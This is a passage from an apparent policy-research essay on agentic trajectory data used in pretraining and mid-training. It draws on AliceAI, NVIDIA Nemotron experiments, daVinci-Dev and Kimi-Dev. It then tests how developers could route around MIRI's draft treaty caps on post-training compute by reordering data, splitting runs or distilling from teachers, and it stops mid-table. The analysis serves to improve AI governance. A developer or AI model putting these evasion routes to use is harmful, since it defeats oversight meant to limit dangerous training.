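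### AliceAI's reasoning and agentic stage

Yandex uses nearly all of these kinds of data in one model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes four stages, all of which Yandex treats as pretraining. After general pretraining, two stages of 50 and 240 billion tokens extend the context. The final stage uses 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agentic data, 1.6% as many as general pretraining. Yandex lists the same learning rate for this stage as for the two before it. The company releases only the checkpoint from the end of this stage, with "Base" in its name.

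Much of the stage focuses on reasoning. To build one mathematics corpus of 27 billion tokens, Yandex started with about 140 billion web documents and ended with about a million competition-level problems. A model solved each problem eight times, and Yandex kept the solutions with the most common answer if at least half of the eight agreed on it. For programming, models wrote contest problems and solutions, and software checked the solutions by running them.

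The agentic data comes from five sources:

- Models generated small database applications with tools to find, create, change and delete records. Agents attempted each task four times, which produced 7 billion tokens.
- Software followed chains of up to ten links between facts in web documents and turned each chain into one difficult search question. Agents' attempts at 10,000 such questions gave about 1 billion tokens.
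- For software engineering, Yandex followed daVinci-Dev and mixed agent trajectories with agentless examples.
- It converted ordinary text that describes a process in several steps into tool-use trajectories.
- It reused trajectories from its own RL runs.

Yandex gives token counts only for the first two, which together would make up about 3% of the stage, so the total share of trajectories is unknown. But if the data includes even a few RL trajectories, then what Yandex calls pretraining uses the output of post-training.

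The trajectories are also formatted like post-training data. Yandex stores each one as a list of messages from the system, user, assistant and tool, plus a "meta" role, and converts it to text with a chat template. It advises anyone who fine-tunes the model to use the same template, to match what the model saw in pretraining. Developers usually teach a chat format in SFT, but this base model has already been trained on one.

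To measure the stage's effect, Yandex gave the checkpoints from before and after it the same "cold-start" fine-tuning, a round of SFT that prepares a model for RL. The later checkpoint then scored higher on all four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%, τ²-Bench from 69.1% to 73.8%, and BFCL from 67.8% to 69.2%. VitaBench, which tests agents on everyday services, rose from 15.7% to 23.6%. Both models had learned the format in SFT, so the stage must have added something beyond the format.

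The 23-point gain on SWE-bench Verified cannot be credited to trajectories alone. The later checkpoint had also trained on difficult mathematics and programming, and on 280 billion more tokens in total. Before any fine-tuning, the stage raised the share of 2026 AIME competition problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 33.3% to 96.7%. This improvement in reasoning may well have helped the model repair software too. Yandex reports that adding software-engineering data (both trajectories and agentless examples) improved its "SWE evaluation" by 3 points. If that experiment is comparable, most of the 23-point gain came from something other than software-engineering data.

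Other comparisons isolate the agentic data better, but Yandex gives no figures for them. An early version of the stage included reasoning data but no tool use. The resulting model did substantially worse on most agentic benchmarks than a Qwen base model of similar active size after both received the same agentic fine-tuning. Adding trajectories from synthetic environments and converted text narrowed the gap substantially, and on some tasks the new model matched or beat Qwen. After identical cold starts, Yandex also ran RL on models pretrained with and without agentic data. RL was more stable and reached higher performance on the models pretrained with agentic data.

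The Yandex report also suggests that developer A, who puts the agentic tokens in a separate last stage, would get a better agent than developer B, who spreads the same tokens through the whole run. Mixing reasoning examples into general pretraining improved Yandex's model, but putting the same data into a separate final stage was "substantially more effective". The company suspects that a model needs general ability before it can benefit from such difficult examples. Trajectories could behave differently from reasoning data, but a developer who hides agentic data by spreading it thinly might have to accept a weaker agent.

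### Where agentic data begins

All of these developers call their data agentic, but many of the documents contain no agent. The table shows how the date bug could appear in different kinds of data, from material people produced while working to the output of RL.

| Kind of data | The date bug in this form | Who chose the actions | Where the replies came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit history | The century test before and after the correction | A programmer | There are none |
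| Build log | A test command, followed by an error for 29 February | A programmer or a script | A real computer |
| Task from a pull request | The complaint and a list of files, then the name of the faulty one | A programmer, with reasoning added by a model | There are none |
| Converted text | A tutorial on debugging dates, rewritten as tool calls and results | A model following the tutorial | A model |
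| Planned first step | The complaint, an analysis and a command to open dates.py | A model | There are none |
| Run with simulated tools | A full repair in which another model plays the computer | A model | A model |
| Recorded agent run | A full repair in a sandbox | A model | A real computer |
| RL rollout | One of the 200 attempts that passed | A model in training | A real computer |

One option is to count only recorded runs and rollouts as agentic. These are the clearest cases, and producing them requires a working environment, which leaves traces. But this definition would exclude the first-order data that seems to have produced most of AgentFounder's gain in the ablations. It would also exclude SynthTools' trajectories, which look like recorded runs but involved no real tools. An inspector might not be able to tell from the text alone whether a test result such as "12 passed" came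 from a real test run or was written by a model.

A broader definition could include any text with commands and results. That would cover simulated runs and most converted documents, but also build logs, shell tutorials and the documentation of almost every programming tool. It would still miss Youtu-LLM's mathematical trajectories, which can consist entirely of reasoning, and ROME's tasks from pull requests, whose answer is an edit or a file name, with no tool call.

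The developers seem to call data agentic if they expect it to teach a model to plan, act and respond to results. This explains why such different documents share a name, but it makes the label depend on facts outside the document. For example, the web pages in MidTool's corpus are ordinary pages that a filter selected because they describe tools. In another developer's general crawl, the same pages would just be pretraining data.

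The most defensible definition of an agent trajectory probably requires that a model chose the actions. Producing such data means deliberately running a model on tasks, and the definition includes planned steps and simulated runs. Converted text is a borderline case because the model follows a procedure that a person wrote. However, the definition would exclude most of ROME's first 500 billion tokens, even though its developers chose them to teach the basic skills of an agent.

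### The models compared

A rule limited to SFT and RL on agentic tasks would not cover any of the stages in the table below under the names their developers use, though it could cover the later training of most of these models. The stages differ widely in size and data but little in their objective, which, where developers state it, is the same next-token prediction used in general pretraining.

| Model or project | Order | Size in tokens | Kind of data | Objective |
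|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFounder | After Qwen3's pretraining, before SFT | About 300 billion | Plans and reasoning without tool use, then expanded trajectories | Next-token prediction on all tokens |
| ROME | After Qwen3's pretraining, before SFT and RL | About 800 billion | Tasks from pull requests and reasoning, then trajectories from stronger models | Next-token prediction |
| Youtu-LLM | Last of four pretraining stages, before SFT and RL | 200 billion of trajectories | About 60% trajectories, some of them purely mathematical | Next-token prediction |
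| daVinci-Dev | Mid-training | 73.1 billion | Pull requests and synthesized data, including trajectories | Presumably next-token prediction |
| SynthTools | After Qwen3's pretraining, with no later training before the tests | Trajectories from a set of 79,925 tasks | Agent runs with simulated tools | Next-token prediction |
| MidTool | After Qwen3's pretraining, before SFT and RL | 20.3 billion | 53% filtered documents, 38% text converted from them, 9% native trajectories | Presumably next-token prediction |
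| AliceAI | Last of four pretraining stages, before SFT and RL | 280 billion | Reasoning, agent runs, converted text and trajectories from RL | Presumably next-token prediction |

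## How much later training early agentic data can replace

A rule that covers only SFT and RL lets developers put agentic data in earlier stages, and several already do. The evasion argument holds only if the model also gains agentic ability from that data and the move is worthwhile for the developer. The best evidence on both conditions comes from Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA, because they varied the amounts of mid-training and SFT separately.

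### NVIDIA's fixed fine-tuning test

Singhal and colleagues measure mid-training by how much of its benefit remains after SFT. They mid-train one copy of a base model, leave another alone, and give both identical SFT on agent trajectories, either short (33 billion tokens) or full (100 billion). Scores had nearly levelled off by the end of the full version. They chose this procedure because tests on the base models did not reliably predict results after SFT.

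Recorded agent runs, which NVIDIA calls traces, make up 10% of the mid-training data. There are over a million traces, containing 30 million tool calls, from more than ten harnesses, the programs that pass a model's tool calls to a computer and return the results. NVIDIA saved its best traces for SFT and used the rest in mid-training, including some from older teacher models. It kept the share small because training on a mixture made mostly of traces would amount to a very long SFT, which can make later RL less effective.

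The table shows the first experiment, on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the software-repair benchmark to nine programming languages.

| Mid-training | SFT tokens | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 billion | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| 100 billion, no traces | 33 billion | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
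| 100 billion, with traces | 33 billion | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| None | 100 billion | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| 100 billion, no traces | 100 billion | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| 100 billion, with traces | 100 billion | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

About 10 billion of the mid-training tokens were traces, but they produced most of the gain. After full SFT, the model trained on them scored higher than the no-traces model by 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.6 on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks and gives noisy results. Without traces, mid-training added about one point on the two SWE-bench versions after full SFT and nothing after short SFT.

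A longer mid-training run started from a version of Lightning already trained on long texts. After full SFT, the Verified score was 60.7% with no mid-training, 64.1% with 100 billion tokens and 64.5% with 500 billion, so nearly all of the gain came from the first 100 billion. The Multilingual score kept rising, from 55.8% to 57.4% and then 62.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, the score rose from 32.0% to 35.5%. Part of that gain probably came from using less context, because the share of attempts that failed by filling the model's context window fell from 4.1% to 0.6%.

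### Trading fine-tuning for mid-training

Lightning's results suggest how far mid-training could make up for lost SFT if a rule forced a developer to cut its agentic SFT from 100 billion tokens to 33 billion. The mid-trained Lightning scores 57.9% on Verified and 56.8% on Multilingual after the short SFT, while the original scores 59.7% and 55.9% after the full SFT.

The extra 67 billion SFT tokens had improved the original model by 2.6 points on Verified and 7.3 on Multilingual. Replacing them with 100 billion tokens of mid-training improved it by 0.8 and 8.2 points, which is about a third of the SFT benefit on Verified and all of it on Multilingual. The one-third figure is very uncertain because these are single runs and a gain of 0.8 points is within their noise.

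Their results for the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super allow the same calculation at two amounts of mid-training. DeepSWE consists of long programming tasks written from scratch.

| Mid-training tokens | SFT tokens | Verified (%) | Multilingual (%) | Pro (%) | DeepSWE (%) | BrowseComp subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 billion | 71.3 | 65.9 | 52.1 | 6.4 | 64.2 |
| 65 billion | 33 billion | 71.9 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 10.4 | 65.0 |
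| 280 billion | 33 billion | 72.1 | 67.4 | 52.2 | 12.4 | 67.2 |
| None | 100 billion | 72.9 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| 280 billion | 100 billion | 74.3 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 15.7 | 64.8 |

Mid-training on 65 billion tokens followed by short SFT uses 98 billion tokens in total, almost the same as full SFT alone. The 65-billion checkpoint also had about 9 billion tokens of long-context training. Full SFT still did better on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was BrowseComp, where longer SFT had lowered the original model's score. SFT was therefore more effective per token, which is unsurprising because only a tenth of the mid-training tokens are traces.

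With 280 billion tokens, mid-training and short SFT scored 12.4% on DeepSWE against 11.7% for full SFT, a difference well within the run-to-run variation of about 2 points. On the three SWE-bench versions, mid-training and short SFT still scored 0.8 to 1.7 points lower than full SFT. The developer would have used more than four mid-training tokens for each SFT token saved.

The extra training is small compared with pretraining. Training on the additional 213 billion tokens takes about 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (213 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.4% of the estimate for Olmo 3's pretraining. Most of the data is public code, and the traces are ones NVIDIA had not chosen for SFT. A developer that already runs mid-training to get a better model would need even fewer additional resources to make the move.

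Early agentic training can also damage other abilities. At the learning rate NVIDIA chose for Lightning because of its agentic gains, 100 billion tokens of mid-training cut the base model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 79.7% to 61.7%. At one-fifth of that rate, the score fell only to 78.8%, but early runs at the lower rate showed smaller gains after SFT. Super, which NVIDIA trained at the lower rate, showed no general decline through 65 billion tokens.

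Mid-training makes up for some of the lost SFT, but cutting SFT would still hurt a developer that mid-trains. With mid-training, going from full to short SFT lowers Lightning's Verified score by 5.6 points and Super's DeepSWE score by 3.3 points. For Lightning, that is more than twice the drop the same cut causes in the original model.

These figures may understate the value of mid-training because the SWE-bench results come from OpenHands, the harness on which Lightning already did best. After full SFT, mid-training added 3.8 points on OpenHands, 19.0 on Codex, and an average of 11.6 across six harnesses. Singhal and colleagues do not report Lightning's short-SFT scores on the other harnesses, so readers cannot calculate how much SFT the mid-training could replace on them.

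Even the "short" SFT involves a lot of agentic training. Its 33 billion tokens are about 80 times the largest SFT set that Moonshot AI used to turn its Kimi-Dev model into an agent. NVIDIA's experiments therefore test a reduction in SFT, which is a much easier test than a ban on agentic SFT would be.

### Agents with little or no fine-tuning

Base models usually perform poorly as agents. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Before They Can Solve* that base models' success rate on agentic coding tasks stays near zero even over many attempts, because the models can't reliably write a well-formed tool call. Coding ability alone does not fix this. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026), models with no agentic training solved between 1.8% and 7.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

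But base models can do much of a coding agent's work if something else operates the tools. Yu and colleagues replayed successful runs by frontier agents and ran the tests after every code change to find the first step at which they passed. They then had a base model continue from the record before that step. For the date bug, the record would include the complaint, the contents of dates.py and any failed edits, and the model would have to write the correction. With 16 attempts per task, the ranking of ten base models on this test was almost the same as the ranking of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.988 (1 would be identical order). Much of what separates a good agent from a poor one therefore seems to be present before post-training, although the habit of using tools is not.

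*daVinci-Dev* (2026) tests whether mid-training can teach that habit too. Its developers ran the agent model GLM-4.6 on tasks built from real pull requests and recorded about 18,500 successful attempts and 55,500 failures. They mid-trained Qwen2.5 base models on these recordings, including each success three times and using no loss mask. They also trained some versions on documents reconstructed from Python pull requests, each giving the issue, the relevant files and the sequence of edits. They then tested the models as agents without any SFT or RL. For comparison, they used SFT to train the original base models on only the successful recordings, for five passes.

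| Training after Qwen2.5's pretraining | Tokens processed | 32 billion parameters, Verified (%) | 72 billion parameters, Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training on recordings | 4.5 billion | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Mid-training on recordings and Python pull requests | 46.4 billion | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| SFT on successful recordings | About 3.5 billion | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Mid-training on the full corpus, then the same SFT | About 77 billion | 56.1 | 58.5 |

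This is the closest thing to a direct test of the evasion argument. The successful recordings are the same in every row. Moving them from SFT into mid-training lowered the larger model's score by only 1.8 points when the pull requests were included, but by 9.5 points when they were not. With the pull requests, the developers had to train on about 13 times as many tokens, and the recordings made up about a tenth of the mixture, similar to the share of traces in NVIDIA's. The recordings were needed too, since the developers found that models could act without SFT only if the mixture included them.

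The test favours early data because the recordings came from SWE-agent, the same harness the developers used for the evaluation, so the model had been trained on exactly the tool format it needed. The results also cover only one benchmark and one family of base models. Early trajectories do not always produce a working agent. Yu and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air-Base, among other base models, and GLM-4.5's mid-training included synthetic agent trajectories. If the released checkpoint comes from after that stage, those trajectories were too few, or too different from the test harness, to make it reliable.

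A developer could also use a very small amount of SFT. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, also started with Qwen2.5-72B. They mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens. A little under half came from real code changes, and the rest were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent-like interaction. They then gave it SFT on written-out reasoning and RL on editing code. Each RL episode was a single response, so a definition of agentic RL that requires several steps would not cover this stage. They saved the model after each stage and gave every version SFT on between 100 and 5,016 agent trajectories.

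The version that had been through RL needed SFT on 100 trajectories (about 8 million tokens) to match the original base model trained on all 5,016 trajectories (about 400 million tokens). The version with only mid-training was weak before SFT, but after training on 200 trajectories it was about level with the versions from the later stages. A rule that exempted small fine-tuning runs would allow training on 200 trajectories, which almost anyone could collect.

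Trajectories can also be useful in a form that is hard to recognize. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned recorded runs into reading exercises. For the date-bug repair, a question could be what dates.py contained after the second edit, or which step last changed a given line. They mid-trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of these exercises and 30 billion tokens of ordinary text, then gave it the same SFT as a model with no mid-training. Each of the three types of exercise improved the results on all 12 agent benchmarks. A mixture of the three also outperformed an equal amount of raw trajectories, with or without a loss mask, so a developer that disguised its agentic data this way might even get a better agent.

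### Replacement or complement

Singhal and colleagues say that mid-training "complements SFT rather than replacing it". One way to check this is to compare mid-training's benefit under weak and strong SFT. If mid-training mostly teaches what SFT would have taught anyway, it should help a lot when SFT is weak and very little when SFT is strong.

The table shows the gain from early training at two levels of SFT. For NVIDIA's models, the two levels are the short and full versions of the same SFT. For the other models, the weaker SFT uses 5,016 public trajectories and the stronger uses the successful recordings from *daVinci-Dev*, so both the amount and the quality of the data change.

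| Model and early training | Benchmark | Gain with weaker SFT (points) | Gain with stronger SFT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, 100 billion tokens | Verified | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Lightning, 100 billion tokens | Multilingual | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Super, 280 billion tokens | Verified | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Super, 280 billion tokens | DeepSWE | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| daVinci-Dev 32B, pull requests only | Verified | +4.7 | +1.1 |
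| daVinci-Dev 72B, pull requests only | Verified | +8.4 | +1.6 |
| Kimi-Dev, mid-training, reasoning SFT and RL | Verified | +10.6 | −0.4 |

In five of the seven rows, the gain shrinks. Kimi-Dev is the most striking case. Its long early training added over ten points with the public trajectories and nothing with the better ones, which looks like one kind of training replacing the other. For Lightning's and Super's Verified scores, the gain grows, although the change for Super is too small to mean much. For software repair, early data and SFT seem to teach largely the same skills, though early data also seems to add some benefit that even 100 billion tokens of SFT does not provide.

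How much early data helps also depends on how well it matches the task. In the small-model experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding code before fine-tuning lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, but adding mathematics or general instructions made no difference. Data that only teaches a model to follow instructions is therefore unlikely to replace SFT for a coding agent.

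### What the early data does to reinforcement learning

Most of these comparisons stop at SFT. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier work on instruction data in pretraining for not testing whether the gains survive heavy SFT and RL.

In a brief test of this at NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues gave Lightning, with and without mid-training, 20 steps of RL after full SFT. The mid-trained model started two points ahead on Verified and finished 2.6 ahead, at 63.0% against 60.4%. Neither model improved much, and the researchers say they can conclude from 20 steps with one random seed only that the lead did not disappear immediately. RL was more efficient with the mid-trained model, whose responses were 12% shorter and broke the required output format about a tenth as often. Yandex also found RL more stable after agentic pretraining, but it gives no figures.

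Developers also have a reason unrelated to regulation to move trajectories out of SFT, which is that long SFT can limit what a model gains from later RL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the same data, then ran identical RL on both versions. The longer-trained model averaged slightly higher before RL (10.0% against 9.1%) but lower afterward (14.9% against 17.0%). After long SFT, it put almost all its probability on a single next token at each step, so it tried few alternatives during RL.

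The evidence for agents is more mixed. In the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.3% on simulated retail customer service when RL followed long SFT, and 78.3% when it followed moderate SFT. On airline customer service, the model scored higher with long SFT, 19.9% to 16.1%, although the paper's text describes a drop on both. Thirty-two passes is also far more than developers normally use. The damage can be repaired by averaging the overtrained mathematics model's parameters with those of its base model and resetting a small share of its neurons, which raised its score after RL to 17.5%.

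*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a model that scores higher after SFT can score well below a weaker one after the same RL. It attributes this to the mismatch between the model that wrote the SFT data and the model that later learns from its own attempts. Scores after SFT, including those in the substitution tables, are therefore an uncertain guide to the finished agent's performance. The same mismatch limits how much early trajectory data a developer can use, since those trajectories also come from another model. NVIDIA's cap of 10% to 15% is a precaution against this, but nobody has published a test of where the limit lies.

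Early data can also determine whether RL works at all. When Wang and colleagues applied RL to Llama 3.2 3B for mathematics, the model began answering immediately and then repeating itself until it reached its output limit, and its scores barely rose. When they first mid-trained the model on mathematical text and worked reasoning, RL raised its scores to match those of Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Long reasoning examples gave the largest gains but also made RL unstable, with sudden drops in performance.

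The cleanest study of the trade-off uses an artificial world. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare the two, they converted RL into equivalent training tokens:

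T_RL ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

where N is the number of RL samples, r the number of attempts at each (6) and L the length of an attempt in tokens (2,048). Each RL token thus costs about as much as 1.67 mid-training tokens.

On new problems of 11 to 14 operations, the best single-attempt accuracy came from spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered, spending 80% on RL worked better. Mid-training followed by RL also beat RL alone on these hardest problems by 10.8 percentage points. If agents behave the same way, early data can replace most of the RL needed for tasks close to the training examples, but RL remains important for tasks well beyond them.

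Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data used a second setting for the problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was zero or 0.1%, RL could not transfer the skill to the new setting. When simple two-operation examples in that setting made up 1% of pretraining, RL extended the skill to problems with 20 operations. Developer B, who spreads trajectories through the whole run at a share of 1%, might therefore include enough for later RL to extend. The experiments used tiny models doing arithmetic, so the 1% figure may not apply to agents.

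### The teacher behind the trajectories

Agent trajectories need an agent to produce them. GLM-5.2 generated most of NVIDIA's SFT data, and GLM-4.6 generated the recordings in *daVinci-Dev*. The public trajectories that Yang and colleagues used came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their written-out reasoning came from DeepSeek R1. Human work is a poor substitute because expert trajectories are expensive to collect, as *daVinci-Dev* notes, and programmers' pull requests lack the tool use a model needs in order to act.

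A developer can therefore comply with a ban on agentic RL and still benefit from RL that somebody else did, by training on a teacher model's outputs. The teacher may come from another company or country, or may predate the rule. An inspector who looked only at the new model's training run would find next-token prediction on text. To stop this, a rule would have to cover the teacher's outputs as well as its training, and large sets of such outputs are already public.

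Relying on a teacher model also limits what the evasion can achieve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, and the Kimi-Dev model trained on its trajectories solved 48.6%. A student can still exceed its teacher's average, because a developer can discard the teacher's failed attempts. About three-quarters of GLM-4.6's recorded attempts failed their tests, so a student trained only on the rest learns from better work than GLM-4.6 usually produces. A developer could then use each new model as the next teacher, though progress can stall after repeated rounds of filtering and imitation.

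Replacing later training with early agentic data would most help a developer trying to catch up with existing agents. A developer at the frontier has no stronger agent to copy, and evidence from arithmetic suggests it would lose the most performance on the hardest and least familiar tasks. A rule on agentic RL could therefore slow the most advanced developers even if it did little to stop others from reproducing existing agents.

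## Rules whose limits depend on the phase

Agentic data used early in training can replace much of later training. If a phase-based rule lets the developer decide where a phase ends, the developer can put that data wherever the limit is looser. But few legal texts set different limits for different phases. The clearest example is a draft treaty that no government has adopted. The European Union's rules also refer to pretraining, but for another purpose.

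### The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organization that expects superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it with current methods, to cause human extinction. Its Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, mainly by limiting training compute. They would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can measure those until a model exists. The draft has four levels:

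- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer may train without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it must report the run in advance, get approval and use only techniques on an official whitelist.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans any training run.
- For post-training, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

The stakes of classification are high. If a developer breaks these limits without authorization, the coalition presumes that it is trying to build superintelligence.

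The last limit is a tenth of the general one, so the definition of post-training matters. Scher and colleagues define pretraining as the run that first optimizes a model's parameters on large datasets to learn general patterns, "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". It can include supervised learning and even "reinforcement-based optimization", if these come before the adaptation. Post-training is any run after pretraining. They also count all training of a model created before the treaty took effect as post-training.

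This definition does not depend on the training objective, so reinforcement learning on pretraining text, as in RLP, would count as pretraining. A developer could even argue that RL in thousands of varied environments counts too, because it teaches general patterns and does not adapt the model to any particular task. The boundary therefore depends only on the order of training and the meaning of "adaptation", a term the draft does not define.

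### The same tokens in one run or two

Suppose that, after the treaty takes effect, a developer builds a new model with 100 billion active parameters. It has 1 trillion tokens of general text and 500 billion tokens of agent trajectories. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, the general text takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the trajectories take

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10²³ FLOP

If the developer finishes the general run and then starts another for the trajectories, the second run is post-training and uses three times the permitted compute. If the developer instead schedules the trajectories as the last third of a single run, the total is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the general cap. The tokens, their order, the loss and the final model could be identical in both cases.

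The developer could also use about 667 billion tokens of agentic trajectories within the single run, compared with at most about 167 billion in a separate post-training run.

On this literal reading, premise 1 of the evasion argument holds. But the wording also supports at least two other readings. One ends pretraining at the first batch of agentic data, even mid-run. Another follows the commentary on Article IV, which sets the caps. There, Scher and colleagues write that the post-training cap is "meant to apply" to models created before the treaty. Many of those models were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and their parameters are public, so nobody can stop people from using them. The cap is there to prevent large modifications.

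The table applies the three readings to the example, with compute counted separately for each run.

| How the developer arranges the data | Phases follow the developer's runs | Pretraining ends at the first agentic batch | Lower cap applies only to older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs, trajectories in the second | Over the cap | Over the cap | Allowed |
| One run, trajectories at the end | Allowed | Over the cap | Allowed |
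| One run, trajectories mixed in throughout | Allowed | Over the cap | Allowed |

The developer gains from moving the data only under the first reading. The third removes the incentive because a new model faces the same cap in every phase. However, the treaty text bans "any post-training run" over the limit, with no exception for new models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also states the ban without that exception. If the commentary gives the real intention, the negotiators would have to correct the text.

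The definition works well for older models because it depends on when a model was made, which a developer cannot change by rearranging the data. Someone further training GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters, could use up to about 417 billion tokens in one run, regardless of what the tokens contained or what the developer called the stage.

### Whether successive runs add up

The developer in the example could get around the lower cap more easily, without moving any data, by splitting its 500 billion tokens of trajectories into four post-training runs of 125 billion tokens. Each run would use 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, under the cap of 10²³.

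Article IV applies its caps to a "training run", and neither that article nor the definitions include a clause that adds successive runs together. But the definition of a training run, "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", is broad enough that a lawyer could describe four consecutive stages as one process. Scher and colleagues also write in their summary that they limit "total training FLOP", which suggests they had the sum in mind.

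A single total would not work for older models, though. Many already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so any further training would break the limit, but MIRI explicitly allows people to keep post-training these models up to the lower cap. The treaty would need two running totals, one for all training of a new model and one for any training of an older model since the treaty began. The second would be hard to keep because different people can train copies of the same public model and pass them on.

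A developer could escape notice by splitting the trajectories into runs below 10²² FLOP, but not by splitting them into four, since each of those four runs would be above 10²² FLOP and need approval. MIRI estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could do 10²² FLOP of training in about a week. Ten such weeks would add up to the whole post-training allowance, and the developer would not have to report any of it.

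### What a strict reading does to code and mathematics

A strict reading of "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation" could close the single-run loophole. Under that reading, learning to repair software with tools is a task, so pretraining ends when the first trajectory appears in the training data. The trajectories at the end of the run then count as post-training at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the developer has broken the rule.

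This works for developer A, who trains on agentic data in a separate last stage, but it gives a strange result for developer B, who spreads the data evenly. B's first batch contains trajectories, so nearly the whole run becomes post-training. B could object that no adaptation has taken place at that point because a model with random parameters has nothing to adapt yet, and the draft gives no way to settle that dispute.

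The larger problem is the word "domain". Code and mathematics are domains, and developers have added extra helpings of both to pretraining for years. Yandex's general pretraining of AliceAI included plenty of both. With about 3 billion active parameters and 17.5 trillion tokens, it took roughly

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (17.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a third of the general cap but three times the post-training cap. If the first batch of mathematics ended pretraining, the treaty would ban a run of this kind even though it contains no agent trajectories. How the treaty would treat a separate mid-training stage depends on its size. Olmo 3's mid-training, at 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, would need approval but stay under the post-training cap, while GLM-5's, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, would exceed it.

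Applied consistently, this reading would lower the limit for nearly every model from the general cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³, because any broad web crawl contains program code and worked exercises. MIRI might accept a lower limit, since it regards its thresholds as provisional and prefers to err on the side of caution. But the treaty should then state the lower limit explicitly, because developers would otherwise plan training runs assuming the higher one applied.

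A regulator could try to limit the strict reading to agentic data, but the outcome would depend on how it defined agentic data. If the definition requires that a model chose the actions, most of ROME's first 500 billion agentic tokens would still count as pretraining. The regulator would also need to set a minimum share of agentic data, because otherwise a single agent transcript scraped from the web could end a model's pretraining.

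### The whitelist and the inspectors' veto

The draft supplements its definitions with a review before any run above 10²² FLOP. The developer must hand over all of its training code, give supervised access to all of its data and estimate the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Either side may refuse or demand changes, and Article IV does not limit their reasons. The developer with the single run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would have to show the inspectors the trajectories in advance, and they could reject the run.

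That is a strong safeguard, but it replaces a rule with a judgment. Inspectors who thought the run was lawful under the literal definition might feel bound to approve it. Two countries could also disagree over whose developers deserve the generous reading. Numerical caps are supposed to prevent such disputes, and Scher and colleagues defend them partly on the ground that arms-control treaties use numbers to avoid arguments about qualitative language.

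The whitelist is more promising because it applies to every phase. Inspectors must check that a monitored run uses only listed techniques, whether the developer calls the run pretraining or post-training. MIRI expects the list to include methods that existed before the treaty and exclude later inventions. Next-token prediction on agent trajectories is already established, so it would probably be listed by default, though the coalition's technical body could leave it off or attach conditions. Scher and colleagues count data curation and data generation among the methods used to build frontier models, which suggests that the list could cover the choice of data as well as the algorithm. An entry that limited agentic data in all monitored runs would close the loophole without defining pretraining.

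Another article restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This would cover a technique designed to get around the caps, but it depends on purpose, and a developer who copied Alibaba's or Yandex's recipe for early agentic training could say it was motivated by the published results.

If evasion became common, the technical body's director could immediately lower the compute thresholds for up to 30 days without the agreement of the coalition's Executive Council. The director could also use this emergency power to change how large unmonitored chip clusters can be and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definitions. The director could therefore respond to a disguised post-training run by lowering the general cap for everybody, but could not immediately redefine pretraining.

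### How much agentic training fits under the caps

The example of 100 billion active parameters and 500 billion tokens is large compared with most agentic training that developers have described. The table gives estimated compute for several real stages and shows how the draft would treat each as a separate post-training run. The estimates leave out the extra compute for attention over long sequences and the compute used to generate the data.

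| Stage | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Treatment as post-training |
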